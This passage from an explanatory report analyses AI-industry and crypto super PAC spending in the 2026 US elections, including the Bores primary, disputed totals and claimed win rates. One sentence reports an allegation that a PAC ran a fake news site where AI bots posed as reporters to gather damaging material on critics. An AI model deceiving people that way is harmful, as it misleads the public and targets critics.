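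Critics say, more simply, that AI is unpopular and an honest ad would lose votes. That could well be true of Leading the Future, but Public First also left AI out of many of its ads, even though its position polls well. This suggests that the groups really did think other subjects would move more votes, whatever other worries they had. The omission is also somewhat at odds with Public First Action's wish to make AI a standard campaign topic.

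Some ads did mention AI. At least one ad against Bores brought up AI safety, according to the News Times version of Wieder's article (2026). In Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran an ad promoting AI and warning that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit", White reported. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, has also advertised for a national AI law. The network was much more willing to discuss AI in policy ads than in election ads.

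Voters still saw ads about AI, often from the groups' opponents. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about AI, data centres or large technology companies. It found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. One of the 2026 ads attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican House candidate in North Carolina, for her support from an AI super PAC. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help her in the primary.

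Tech Oversight wants Democrats to run on this issue, so its claim that the message is effective calls for some caution. Many of the ads were also about the cost of living and blamed technology companies. But the Buckhout ad shows that a super PAC can keep AI out of its own ads and still give an opponent the chance to campaign on it.

### Can voters tell who is speaking?

Critics of the ads most often object that voters can't tell who paid for them or what the donors want. Usamah Andrabi, writing in The Nation, accused the AI lobby of "flooding the airwaves with ads that don't mention AI at all", as quoted in AlterNet's *Explosive warning issued about who's really pulling Trump's strings*. Andrabi also criticised the groups' opaque names. Only a very well-informed viewer would connect Jobs and Democracy, or Defending Our Values, with a dispute over AI law.

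Anyone who saw the McAdams ad could use FEC records to trace it from Think Big to the network's donors, but few will. Leading the Future disclosed its first big donors in a January filing, before any of the primaries, so White's argument that voters learn who funded a campaign only after the election is too strong in this case.

The objection is stronger against Public First. A viewer who traced the Allred ad would reach Public First Action, a nonprofit whose donors are mostly unknown. If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition that it not use the company's gifts to influence elections, other donors paid for its share of the ads.

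Some paid messages may not have looked like ads. In May, Tech Oversight (2026) criticised Leading the Future and its affiliates over paid influencer posts that didn't disclose who was funding them, including some by influencers described as "left-leaning female lifestyle and family". It also cited research in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site that used AI bots posing as reporters to gather damaging material on the industry's critics.

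With better labels, voters would know who paid for an ad but not why. If a disclaimer named Andreessen Horowitz under the words "MAGA warrior," a Texas Republican would still have to guess that the firm cared about state AI laws. The groups can fairly reply that advertisers don't have to explain their motives, and that an ad's claims about a candidate may be true whoever pays for it. But a Democrat who liked the McAdams ad because it opposed MAGA might have wanted to know that the same fund was paying to elect a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

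## What happened in the 2026 primaries?

Crypto and AI groups got the winner they wanted in most of the 2026 primaries they entered, but they lost some of the most expensive ones. On election night, White's tracker listed $133.8 million of spending on primaries and runoffs for 88 of the seats on the November ballot. The groups had achieved their goal in 80 of those seats, missed it in four and had mixed results in the other four. However, 28 per cent of the money had gone to the losing side. Two Democratic primaries, for a House seat in Manhattan and a Senate seat in Illinois, account for well over half of that losing money.

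### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores is a member of the New York State Assembly who used to work for the data company Palantir. In October 2025, he entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Jerry Nadler was retiring from Congress. His main opponents were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, and Micah Lasher, another assembly member and Nadler's choice to succeed him.

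Bores was the lead Assembly sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Besides setting the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the law requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan to keep their models from contributing to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

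The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul got the ban removed in negotiations before signing the bill in December, which brought the law closer to California's SB 53. The law's requirements begin in 2027, so no company had been required to comply by the time of the Manhattan primary.

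Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, before Hochul had signed the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which supports regulation, congratulated him the same day and said the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety.

### How the money grew

Public First entered the race three months later. On 19 February its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, announced $450,000 to support Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By then Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent $1.1 million against him.

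| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores | Other AI safety groups, for Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.45 million | none listed |
| March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million | none listed |
| 21 May | $3.3 million | $2.3 million | $3.5 million planned |
| 4 June | $4.2 million | $3.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Final | $8.2 million | $15.0 million | about $4.2 million |

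The March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. At the time, each network had a poll that it said showed its ads were working. Public First's poll showed Bores in the lead, but Leading the Future's did not. Campaigns and their allies usually release only the polls that help them, so both polls are weak evidence. The May figures come from Moore. The planned $3.5 million was for Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back.

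Most of the support for Bores came late. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported to the FEC on 10 June that it had spent $3.9 million on the race. Its final total was $15 million, so it spent roughly three-quarters of its money in the last two weeks before the vote on 23 June. Some voters had already cast their ballots by then. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, published as people went to the polls, put the group's spending at $10 million, and West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* put it at about $11 million after the result. Even reporters following the race closely were probably working from figures several million dollars out of date.

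### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI spending on the race range from roughly $20 million to more than $29 million, largely because they cover different groups. Transformer's December figures show that Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting Bores and Think Big spent $8.16 million opposing him, a total of $23.2 million for the two networks. Sledge puts their total at $21.3 million.

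The difference of nearly $2 million comes from the spending in support of Bores. Citation Needed puts Jobs and Democracy's support at only $13.2 million, which, with the $8.2 million spent against Bores, roughly matches Sledge's total. A letter from the group's treasurer to the FEC, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), shows how two people could count its spending and get different answers. The treasurer explained that a digital ad purchase stayed on the quarterly list of independent expenditures after the vendor refunded it, while some donated production work appeared on a 24-hour report but not on the quarterly list. He blamed the FEC's filing software for both. He also acknowledged the FEC's concern about the timing of some 48-hour reports and promised better procedures.

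The letter covers the period up to 3 June, before most of the spending on Bores, so it doesn't account for the missing $1.8 million. But it shows that late reports and amendments can change the totals. Transformer's figure is better because it dates from 1 December, which left more time for corrections. Stan also gives about $15 million.

The larger totals include other groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million from all the AI safety groups, including You Can Push Back and the smaller super PAC Dream NYC. WYSU reports more than $29 million from "AI and tech groups", a wider category.

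Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, Transformer had found $186,000 in donations from Anthropic staff, $73,800 from Google staff and $57,500 from OpenAI staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile helping to pay for the ads against Bores.

### A win that is hard to score

Lasher beat Bores 39.1 per cent to 35.0 per cent in the Associated Press count given in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Schlossberg came a distant third. According to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, the ad-tracking firm AdImpact ranked the contest as the second most expensive House primary on record, behind that year's primary in Kentucky's 4th district.

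Leading the Future used its ads only to oppose Bores, and he lost. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of the group's first victories in a competitive election. But the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". If Leading the Future wanted fewer supporters of AI regulation in Congress, the $8.2 million it spent did not achieve that.

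Lasher's record is awkward for Public First too. The New Republic reported that on primary day Jobs and Democracy was describing the race as one between the RAISE Act's author and its co-sponsor. The description was accurate, and it was convenient for a group that might be about to lose. It also raises the question of why the group had spent $15 million backing one supporter of AI safety law over another. Bores knew the subject better and would probably have done more on it in Congress, but the two men would probably have voted the same way most of the time.

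Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks were mainly sending a message to other politicians. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show legislators they would become targets if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input. Public First, he said, wanted to show them they could count on its support, and to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

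On this reading, Bores's defeat is still significant despite Lasher's victory. Think Big spent nothing against Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. A state legislator might conclude that voting for an AI safety bill is fairly safe but being its lead sponsor is not. This would matter even if all the bill's supporters kept their seats, because somebody has to write the bill and spend months pushing it through. But the same legislator would also notice that Bores attracted $19 million in support and lost by about four points.

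Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The attacks did make Bores better known, and they gave him a story that most state legislators running for Congress don't have. But Calvin's side had an incentive to play down the defeat, and little-known candidates in crowded primaries normally start in single digits. Bores also had seven months of campaigning and a lot of friendly advertising between the first attack and the vote, so nobody can isolate the effect of the backlash.

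Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's loss. Asked about it, co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the defeat. The group may equally have had little to celebrate because Lasher had also promised to regulate the industry.

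Lasher had strong advantages unrelated to AI. Besides Nadler's backing, he had the support of former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bloomberg was the only funder of Stand For New York, a super PAC that spent $10 million to support Lasher, more than Think Big spent against Bores. Rogelberg writes that people expected Lasher to win, although Gizmodo reported on primary day that the latest polls showed him tied with Bores. Voters were also probably not thinking much about AI. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue.

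The support for Bores also left him open to criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that at a debate on 4 June, Lasher suggested within minutes that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies behind his campaign. Bores was running as the candidate who would stand up to AI companies, but by then more AI money was supporting him than opposing him.

Before the vote, Bores wrote in an op-ed that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI, according to Gizmodo. If they did give that advice, many candidates ignored it and ran ads about AI or large technology companies.

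### The AI groups' other primaries

The other AI primaries were cheaper, and the two networks rarely opposed each other. Kovacevich said that by late June they had fought over the same race only in Manhattan.

Leading the Future had mixed results in Illinois's March primaries. Think Big spent $1.43 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd district and $1.14 million on Melissa Bean in the 8th, according to Transformer. Both were former members of Congress trying to return. Jackson, who had gone to prison for misusing campaign money, lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner, but Bean won. Laurie Buckhout, the Republican the network backed in North Carolina's 1st district, also won her primary.

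Public First had its own success in North Carolina, where Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million supporting Valerie Foushee, the Democratic incumbent in the 4th district. It was the group's second-largest campaign, well behind the one for Bores. Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam, a county commissioner who challenged her from the left. The race was close enough that the money could have affected the result, but so could many other factors.

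Many of the networks' other wins are less informative, because the candidates already held the seats. Think Big spent $638,280 on Rob Menendez in New Jersey and $292,419 on Val Hoyle in Oregon, and both won their primaries. Super PACs from both industries spent a total of $2.8 million helping Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, in his primary, and he won renomination on the same day that Bores lost.

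### State legislatures

Meta's committees put their money into state races, where a few thousand dollars can pay for a large share of the advertising. Forge the Future worked in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an online tracker, shows that they had spent $1.6 million between them by 6 March. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $1.9 million up to 22 June, so most of that spending came in the first weeks of the primary season. In one batch of filings, the Illinois committee reported spending $66,000 across four races. These candidates don't appear in White's counts of wins and losses.

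The best-known state result was Doug Fiefia's win in the June Republican primary for a Utah Senate seat. Fiefia, a member of the Utah House of Representatives, had sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop, and he campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. Axios took his win, together with Lasher's, as a sign that challenging the industry isn't politically toxic.

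Opposing data centres wasn't a reliable way to win either. On the same day, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee lost a Republican primary to Utah congressman Blake Moore after trying to make a huge proposed data centre a central issue. Moore had not opposed the project outright but said local people should have a say over water and other resources.

### Crypto's better record

Crypto groups did better than AI groups in competitive primaries. According to White, they spent $48.5 million on such contests, and $30.8 million of it, or 64 per cent, backed winners. They got the result they wanted in 11 contests and failed in six.

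They also spent $28.1 million in 49 primaries where their candidate was the favourite, and won every one. Counting these races raises their record from 11 wins in 17 to 60 in 66.

The groups' most valuable wins were in open Republican Senate primaries, with Representatives Barry Moore in Alabama and Andy Barr in Kentucky. The Republican nominee usually wins in both states, and either man could hold a Senate seat for decades. In Democratic House primaries, the groups helped Adrian Boafo win in Maryland's 5th district and Jasmine Clark win in Georgia's 13th.

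Spending by crypto groups also helped to unseat Representative Al Green, a Texas Democrat on the House committee that handles crypto bills. He lost to Christian Menefee, who was 40 years younger, after Texas Republicans redrew the state's districts and left the two Houston Democrats competing for one seat.

The worst failure was in Illinois, where the groups spent $10.3 million to stop Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate. Stratton, who had Governor JB Pritzker's support, won anyway. Fairshake had spent almost exactly as much against Katie Porter in California in 2024 and had advertised her defeat as a warning to others. Excluding Stratton's race, about 81 per cent of crypto's money in competitive primaries backed winners.

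Stratton's victory weakens the industry's claim that its spending defeated Porter. Fairshake used the same method and spent a similar sum against both candidates, in large Democratic states, but only Porter lost. This is consistent with Porter having lost mainly for other reasons. Stratton went on to win in November, so Fairshake now faces a new senator who knows how much it spent to keep her out.

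Crypto groups also lost two House primaries where they spent less. They spent $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in Illinois's 7th district and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida's 24th, but both won their Democratic primaries. White wrote at the time that it was unclear whether these defeats were the start of a backlash against technology money or the groups had simply picked strong opponents. The primaries alone can't settle this, because three losses are too few and voters in Texas had shown no sign of punishing Menefee for benefiting from such money.

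The table lists the main contests. The amounts cover the primary campaigns. White's published total does not give separate amounts for Moore and Barr.

| Primary | Group | Amount | Side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic | Think Big | $8.2 million | Against Bores | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, Democratic | Jobs and Democracy | $15.0 million | For Bores | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, Democratic | Other AI safety groups | About $4.2 million | For Bores | Bores lost |
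| New York 15th, Democratic | Crypto and AI groups | $2.8 million | For Torres | Torres won |
| Illinois 2nd, Democratic | Think Big | $1.4 million | For Jackson | Jackson lost |
| Illinois 8th, Democratic | Think Big | $1.1 million | For Bean | Bean won |
| North Carolina 1st, Republican | Leading the Future network | $0.5 million | For Buckhout | Buckhout won |
| North Carolina 4th, Democratic | Jobs and Democracy | $1.6 million | For Foushee | Foushee won |
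| Illinois Senate, Democratic | Crypto groups | $10.3 million | Against Stratton | Stratton won |
| Illinois 7th, Democratic | Crypto groups | $2.5 million | Against Ford | Ford won |
| Florida 24th, Democratic | Crypto groups | $2.1 million | Against Gilbert | Gilbert won |
| Texas 18th, Democratic | Crypto groups | Nearly $5 million | Against Green | Green lost to Menefee |
| Alabama Senate, Republican | Crypto groups | Part of the $30.8 million | For Moore | Moore won |
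| Kentucky Senate, Republican | Crypto groups | Part of the $30.8 million | For Barr | Barr won |

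## What happened in the November 2026 general election?

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. This was a bad result for the crypto industry, whose super PACs had spent almost three-quarters of their money helping Republicans. By the next morning, Democrats had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to the Associated Press count in Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for...* (2026). Their gains in the House later passed 40 seats. They won Senate races in Texas, South Carolina and Kansas, a state that had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) called it the party's best result since Watergate by some measures.

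A swing this large makes it hard to judge the groups by their results. Republicans lost the Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups had spent $81,000, and in Ohio, where crypto groups had spent $64 million. White counted twelve competitive general elections with a result by the morning of 4 November. The side that crypto or AI groups supported had lost nine of them, and the groups had spent $74.7 million on those nine races.

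### Ohio

The Ohio race was a special election for the Senate seat that JD Vance gave up to become vice president. Jon Husted, the Republican who held the seat, ran against Sherrod Brown, a Democrat whom Fairshake had helped to defeat in 2024. Crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The total was the most they had ever spent on a single race and nearly five times what they spent on any other race in 2026.

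Brown won decisively, Lang and Price reported in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (2026). Political strategists had treated the race as a test of the crypto industry's power because Senate Democrats had blocked the Clarity Act weeks earlier.

The national swing probably explains much of the result. Brown had lost only narrowly in 2024, when Trump easily carried the state, so Brown didn't need an extraordinary change to win in a good year for Democrats. The ads may have made Brown's margin smaller, but we can't tell from the result alone. Fairshake announced in 2024 that Brown would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts", but by the same reasoning, the political climate probably explains part of that defeat too.

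The loss still hurts the industry's reputation. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", but Brown is now back in the Senate.

### Crypto's other general elections

Fairshake backed the winner in one of the four close general elections it entered. That was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader. The Republican senator Pete Ricketts, who had voted for the Clarity Act, kept his seat. Republican senators don't usually need this much help in Nebraska, but the party had just lost in neighbouring Kansas, so the race could have gone the other way. It is the industry's best example of a November race where its spending may have changed the result.

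The other two losses were in the House. Mitchell Berman, a Democrat, unseated Bryan Steil in Wisconsin's 1st district, despite $1.9 million in crypto spending. Steil would have lost the chair of the digital assets subcommittee anyway once Democrats won the House, because the majority party chairs the committees, but the industry also lost an ally with experience in the subject. Republican Bill Huizenga lost in Michigan's 4th district, in a race that was still too close to call the morning after the election.

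White puts spending on the three losing candidates, Husted, Steil and Huizenga, at $58.6 million, which is less than the $64 million for Ohio alone. The most likely explanation is that the smaller figure covers only Fairshake's spending, and that other crypto groups paid for at least $5 million of the Ohio campaign.

Those other groups also did badly. The Winklevoss brothers' Digital Freedom Fund, which began spending only after July, put $700,000 into Ashley Hinson's Senate campaign in Iowa and made a last-minute effort for Ken Paxton in Texas. Hinson and Paxton both lost, as did Mike Rogers in Michigan, whom First Principles Digital had supported.

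Crypto super PACs spent $83 million on eight general elections that were competitive or in which they had backed an underdog. Their side lost seven of these, which accounted for $69.5 million of the spending. They also spent $10.4 million on favourites in 31 safer general elections with a result by 13 November, and all 31 favourites won.

The super PACs' primary spending had mixed results in November. Andy Barr won Kentucky's Senate seat after crypto groups had spent nearly $8 million on the Republican primary. That spending, an eighth of the cost of the Ohio race, helped put an ally in the Senate for six years. But La Shawn Ford in Illinois, Oliver Gilbert in Florida and Juliana Stratton also won their general elections, after the industry had spent a total of $14.9 million trying to stop the three Democrats in their primaries.

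The table shows the main November results. Some of the amounts include money from the primaries.

| Race | Money | Side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Crypto, $64 million | For Husted, against Brown | Brown won |
| Nebraska Senate | Crypto, $13.5 million | Against Osborn | Ricketts won |
| South Carolina Senate | AI, about $4.1 million | For Graham | Andrews won |
| Michigan Senate | Crypto, $0.8 million; AI, $1.0 million | For Rogers | El-Sayed won |
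| Texas Senate | Crypto, $1.4 million | For Paxton, against Talarico | Talarico won |
| Iowa Senate | Crypto, $0.7 million; AI, $0.2 million | For Hinson | Turek won |
| Maine Senate | AI, $0.8 million | For Collins | Jackson won |
| Wisconsin 1st | Crypto, $1.9 million | For Steil, against Berman | Berman won |
| Michigan 4th | Crypto, part of the $58.6 million | For Huizenga | Huizenga lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future network, $0.6 million | For Flint | Flint lost |
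| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future network, $0.5 million | For Buckhout | Davis won |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance, $0.6 million | Against Buckhout | Davis won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First network, $0.6 million | Against Evans | Rutinel won |
| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back, $1.0 million | For Rutinel | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First network, $1.0 million; crypto, $0.2 million | For Marques | Figures won |

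### South Carolina and the industry's AI money

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a close general election. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Published figures for the AI money behind Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest is Transformer's, which appears in Gage (2026), *The AI factions*, a guide to the groups that compete over AI policy. White gives nearly $4.1 million for Graham's primary runoff and general election combined. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, gives $4.5 million, and Stan gives $4.8 million for two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. Publication dates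 can't fully explain the differences, since Rouhandeh's higher figure came out several days before White's. White's figure is the easiest to check because the underlying data are public and White specifies which contests it covers. It is safe to put the total at about $4 million, though it may be somewhat higher.

By Rouhandeh's count, no other candidate got even a third as much as Graham from groups promoting the AI industry. Rouhandeh took this as a sign that the industry was desperate to keep its allies, not as a reward for anything special Graham had done for it.

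Gage reports that Leading the Future entered three competitive general elections and lost them all. The losing candidates were Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district, and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st. The network's Republican arm had spent $590,428 on Flint. Counting Buckhout's race as a loss for the network is slightly unfair, because White lists the money for her as primary spending, and she won that primary. Gage also reports that the network won in Florida's 25th district, where it backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, and distinguishes this from its wins in safe seats.

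Alliance for a Better Future, the conservative group that promotes AI, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. All four lost, including Susan Collins, who had represented Maine in the Senate for nearly 30 years.

### The safety groups' wins and losses

Public First did better, but its results split along party lines. In Colorado's 8th district, it spent $600,000 opposing the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel. Chris Larsen's group, You Can Push Back, had earlier spent $977,000 to help Rutinel win the Democratic primary. Democrats Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania, whom Public First supported, also won.

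Scott Wiener also won in San Francisco. As a state senator, he wrote SB 53, California's AI safety law and one of the two main state laws on the subject. Alex Bores, who sponsored the other, is not going to Congress. Wiener's win makes it harder to argue that writing such a law hurts a politician's career, although a Democrat was always going to win that seat.

Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost. It had spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques's primary campaign in Alabama's 2nd district, which Republicans had redrawn in their own favour. Crypto groups also spent more than $200,000 to help Marques against Shomari Figures, a Democrat they had helped to elect in 2024, but Figures won. Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer lost in Texas, and Scott Singer lost in Florida's 25th district. The main exception was Nebraska senator Pete Ricketts. Public First had spent $263,000 on his primary, and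 Fairshake also backed him.

In the Florida race, the AI network that wants light regulation supported the Democrat and the one that wants stronger safeguards supported the Republican, the opposite of what most people would expect. Both networks support candidates in both parties, so in a year like 2026 each was bound to lose some races for reasons that had little to do with AI.

Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, chose targets much better suited to the year. Gage credits them with a combined record of 11 for 11 against the candidates they opposed. Tomorrow Together opposed Husted, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas and four House Republicans. Guardrails Alliance opposed Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely in Arizona's 1st district and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California's 34th.

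Husted is on both lists, so the 11 wins were over ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage rightly warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The wave can't explain the defeat of Gomez, a Democrat, but that is only one race. In *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) called the election a success for supporters of regulation but thought it unclear how much AI had affected the races for Congress.

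The industry ended up spending less than its opponents, but it didn't lose because it had less to spend on ads at the start. Of the $72.3 million that Gage attributes to AI super PACs over the whole cycle, $44.4 million came from groups that want stronger rules and $27.9 million from the Leading the Future side. The campaign for Bores accounts for much of the difference.

### The races that took longer

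On 4 November, four of the races that White was following were too close to call. The Republicans Huizenga, Flint and Feely lost, as did Gomez in California. These losses made election night look worse for Fairshake and Leading the Future, and better for Guardrails Alliance, which had opposed three of the four candidates. By 13 November, the races still undecided on White's list of crypto spending accounted for less than $1 million in total.

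### How Fairshake won 92 per cent of its races

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter *Crypto In America* that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races it entered, or about 92 per cent. White counted dollars instead of races and found that roughly half of the $154.5 million the network spent had gone to the losing side.

White's count of races is close to the spokesman's. It separates races with a favourite from competitive ones, and readers can work out the primary figures from the general election figures.

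| Type of contest | Entered | Won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or likely favourites | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive primaries | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Competitive general elections | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| *All contests* | *92* | *84* | *91%* |

If Fairshake had lost all 18 of its competitive contests, it would still have won 74 out of 92, a success rate of 80 per cent. Favourites sometimes lose, but even if each of those 74 had only a 95 per cent chance, about 70 would be expected to win, for a success rate of about 76 per cent. A group that chose its races this way could therefore be fairly sure of a high success rate before anyone voted.

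If coin tosses had decided the 18 competitive contests, Fairshake would have expected to win nine of them, for a total of 83 out of 92, or 90 per cent. It won ten, which made its overall rate about one percentage point higher than expected by chance.

The rate also isn't a useful measure of the industry's political strength, because it rose slightly in the worse of the two years. The group claimed 91 per cent for 2024, when Brown lost and Fairshake's main Senate candidates won, and 92 per cent for 2026, when Brown returned and the Clarity Act's opponents took over Congress.

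The spokesman counted one more race than White and two more wins. Neither published total comes with a list that would explain the difference, but it could easily come from small scoring choices, such as how to count a candidate who wins a primary and then leaves the race, as one of the crypto groups' candidates did. Both totals must include primaries. On 4 November, Lang and Price reported 29 wins out of 34, with several races undecided. That fits the general election alone, since Fairshake had backed 32 House candidates and entered the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska. If its only losses were the three that White lists, its final general election score was probably 31 out of 34.

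By 13 November, 43 of the 49 favourites whom crypto groups had helped through primaries had also won the general election, four had lost, one had left the race and one was still waiting for a result. Counting primaries as wins means that the four who lost in November still count as successes, even though they will not be able to vote on crypto legislation.

Fairshake's record looks very different when measured by money, because it spent so unevenly across races. Its three losses in competitive general elections cost $58.6 million, or 38 per cent of the $154.5 million it spent. Crypto groups spent another $17.9 million on losses in competitive primaries, and most of that was Fairshake's. Together, these losses come to $76.5 million, equal to about half of Fairshake's total. In a more extreme case, a group that spent $100,000 on each of nine certain winners and $50 million on one loser could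 advertise a 90 per cent success rate even though it had spent 98 per cent of its money on the loser.

Measuring by dollars can also mislead, because one very expensive race can outweigh all the others. About 51 per cent of the money from all the crypto super PACs went to losing sides. Excluding Ohio, the share was about 22 per cent. Fairshake's supporters could fairly say that it made one terrible bet, in Ohio, and that its other choices were reasonable, especially in primaries. But it spent more than a third of its money on Ohio, and that was the race it had most wanted other politicians to notice.

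### What the groups said afterwards

Fairshake has said far less about Ohio than about Nebraska, according to White. Its spokesman Geoff Vetter called the group "the biggest spender in the Nebraska Senate race" and said it was proud to have helped Ricketts. He also said members of the new Congress could choose between protecting "consumers and American jobs" and fighting progress, which sounds much like what the group said when it was winning.

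Others in the industry sounded less confident. Lang and Price found lobbyists asking whether the industry had backed the right candidates. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, thought the results were "souring the political environment for crypto". Before the vote, Ripple's chief legal officer, Stu Alderoty, had said that crypto's position had improved enormously in two years, but he also expected Democrats to investigate Trump's crypto businesses. Investors seemed less worried. Crypto prices fell overnight but recovered, and Bitcoin was above $80,000 the next day.

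Leading the Future said it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". That commitment is hard to test, and a group with unspent money would say the same after a bad election. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI and a colleague of Leading the Future donor Greg Brockman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and its co-founder Brad Carson added, "We showed our might." The first statement is easier to defend than the second. Leading the Future lost its most expensive general election race, but Public First's largest campaign by far was the one for Bores, and most of the Republicans it backed lost in November. Guardrails Alliance said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". Its record helps with that aim even if the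 wave caused most of the defeats, because nervous candidates may notice who lost without asking why.

### What they have left for 2028

Leading the Future has about $20 million left, well below the $34 million in cash that its network reported shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Its general election spending probably explains most of the drop.

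Crypto groups have more money left. Grigera Naón puts their total resources at roughly $260 million and their spending at just over $170 million, which would leave about $90 million. Fairshake's share is less certain. It had $191 million at the end of 2025, received almost no donations in the first five months of 2026 and spent $154.5 million on the elections. That would leave around $40 million before salaries and other costs, plus any donations after May. If the Digital Freedom Fund kept all the Bitcoin it was originally given, that Bitcoin was worth about $15 million on the day after the election.

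These estimates predate the post-election reports, which committees had to file by 3 December. Even those reports will show only part of Public First's money. Its nonprofit had announced about $100 million by July, counting Anthropic's second gift, but doesn't have to tell the FEC how much of that it still holds.

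## Do ads from outside groups change how people vote?

A group's win-loss record can't show whether its ads worked. Suppose the ads add two points to the vote of every candidate the group supports. They wouldn't change the result of a race that would otherwise have been decided by ten points, so the group's record in those races would be the same as if it had spent nothing.

Comparing well-funded candidates with poorly funded ones doesn't help much either, because the groups chose whom to fund partly by their chances of winning. Opponents also bought ads in reply, and the national swing moved every result. Often several groups can claim the same win. Some of Fairshake's candidates in 2024 also had AIPAC's support, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*

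To estimate the effect of ads, researchers compare similar voters who saw different numbers of them for reasons unrelated to their politics. They can't run the ideal test, which would be to hold the same election with and without the ads.

### Neighbours who see different ads

American campaigns buy most of their television time by market, a group of counties that receive the same local stations. The border between two markets often separates counties that are otherwise much alike. In *Political Advertising and Election Results*, Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of these borders, within the same state, during the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012.

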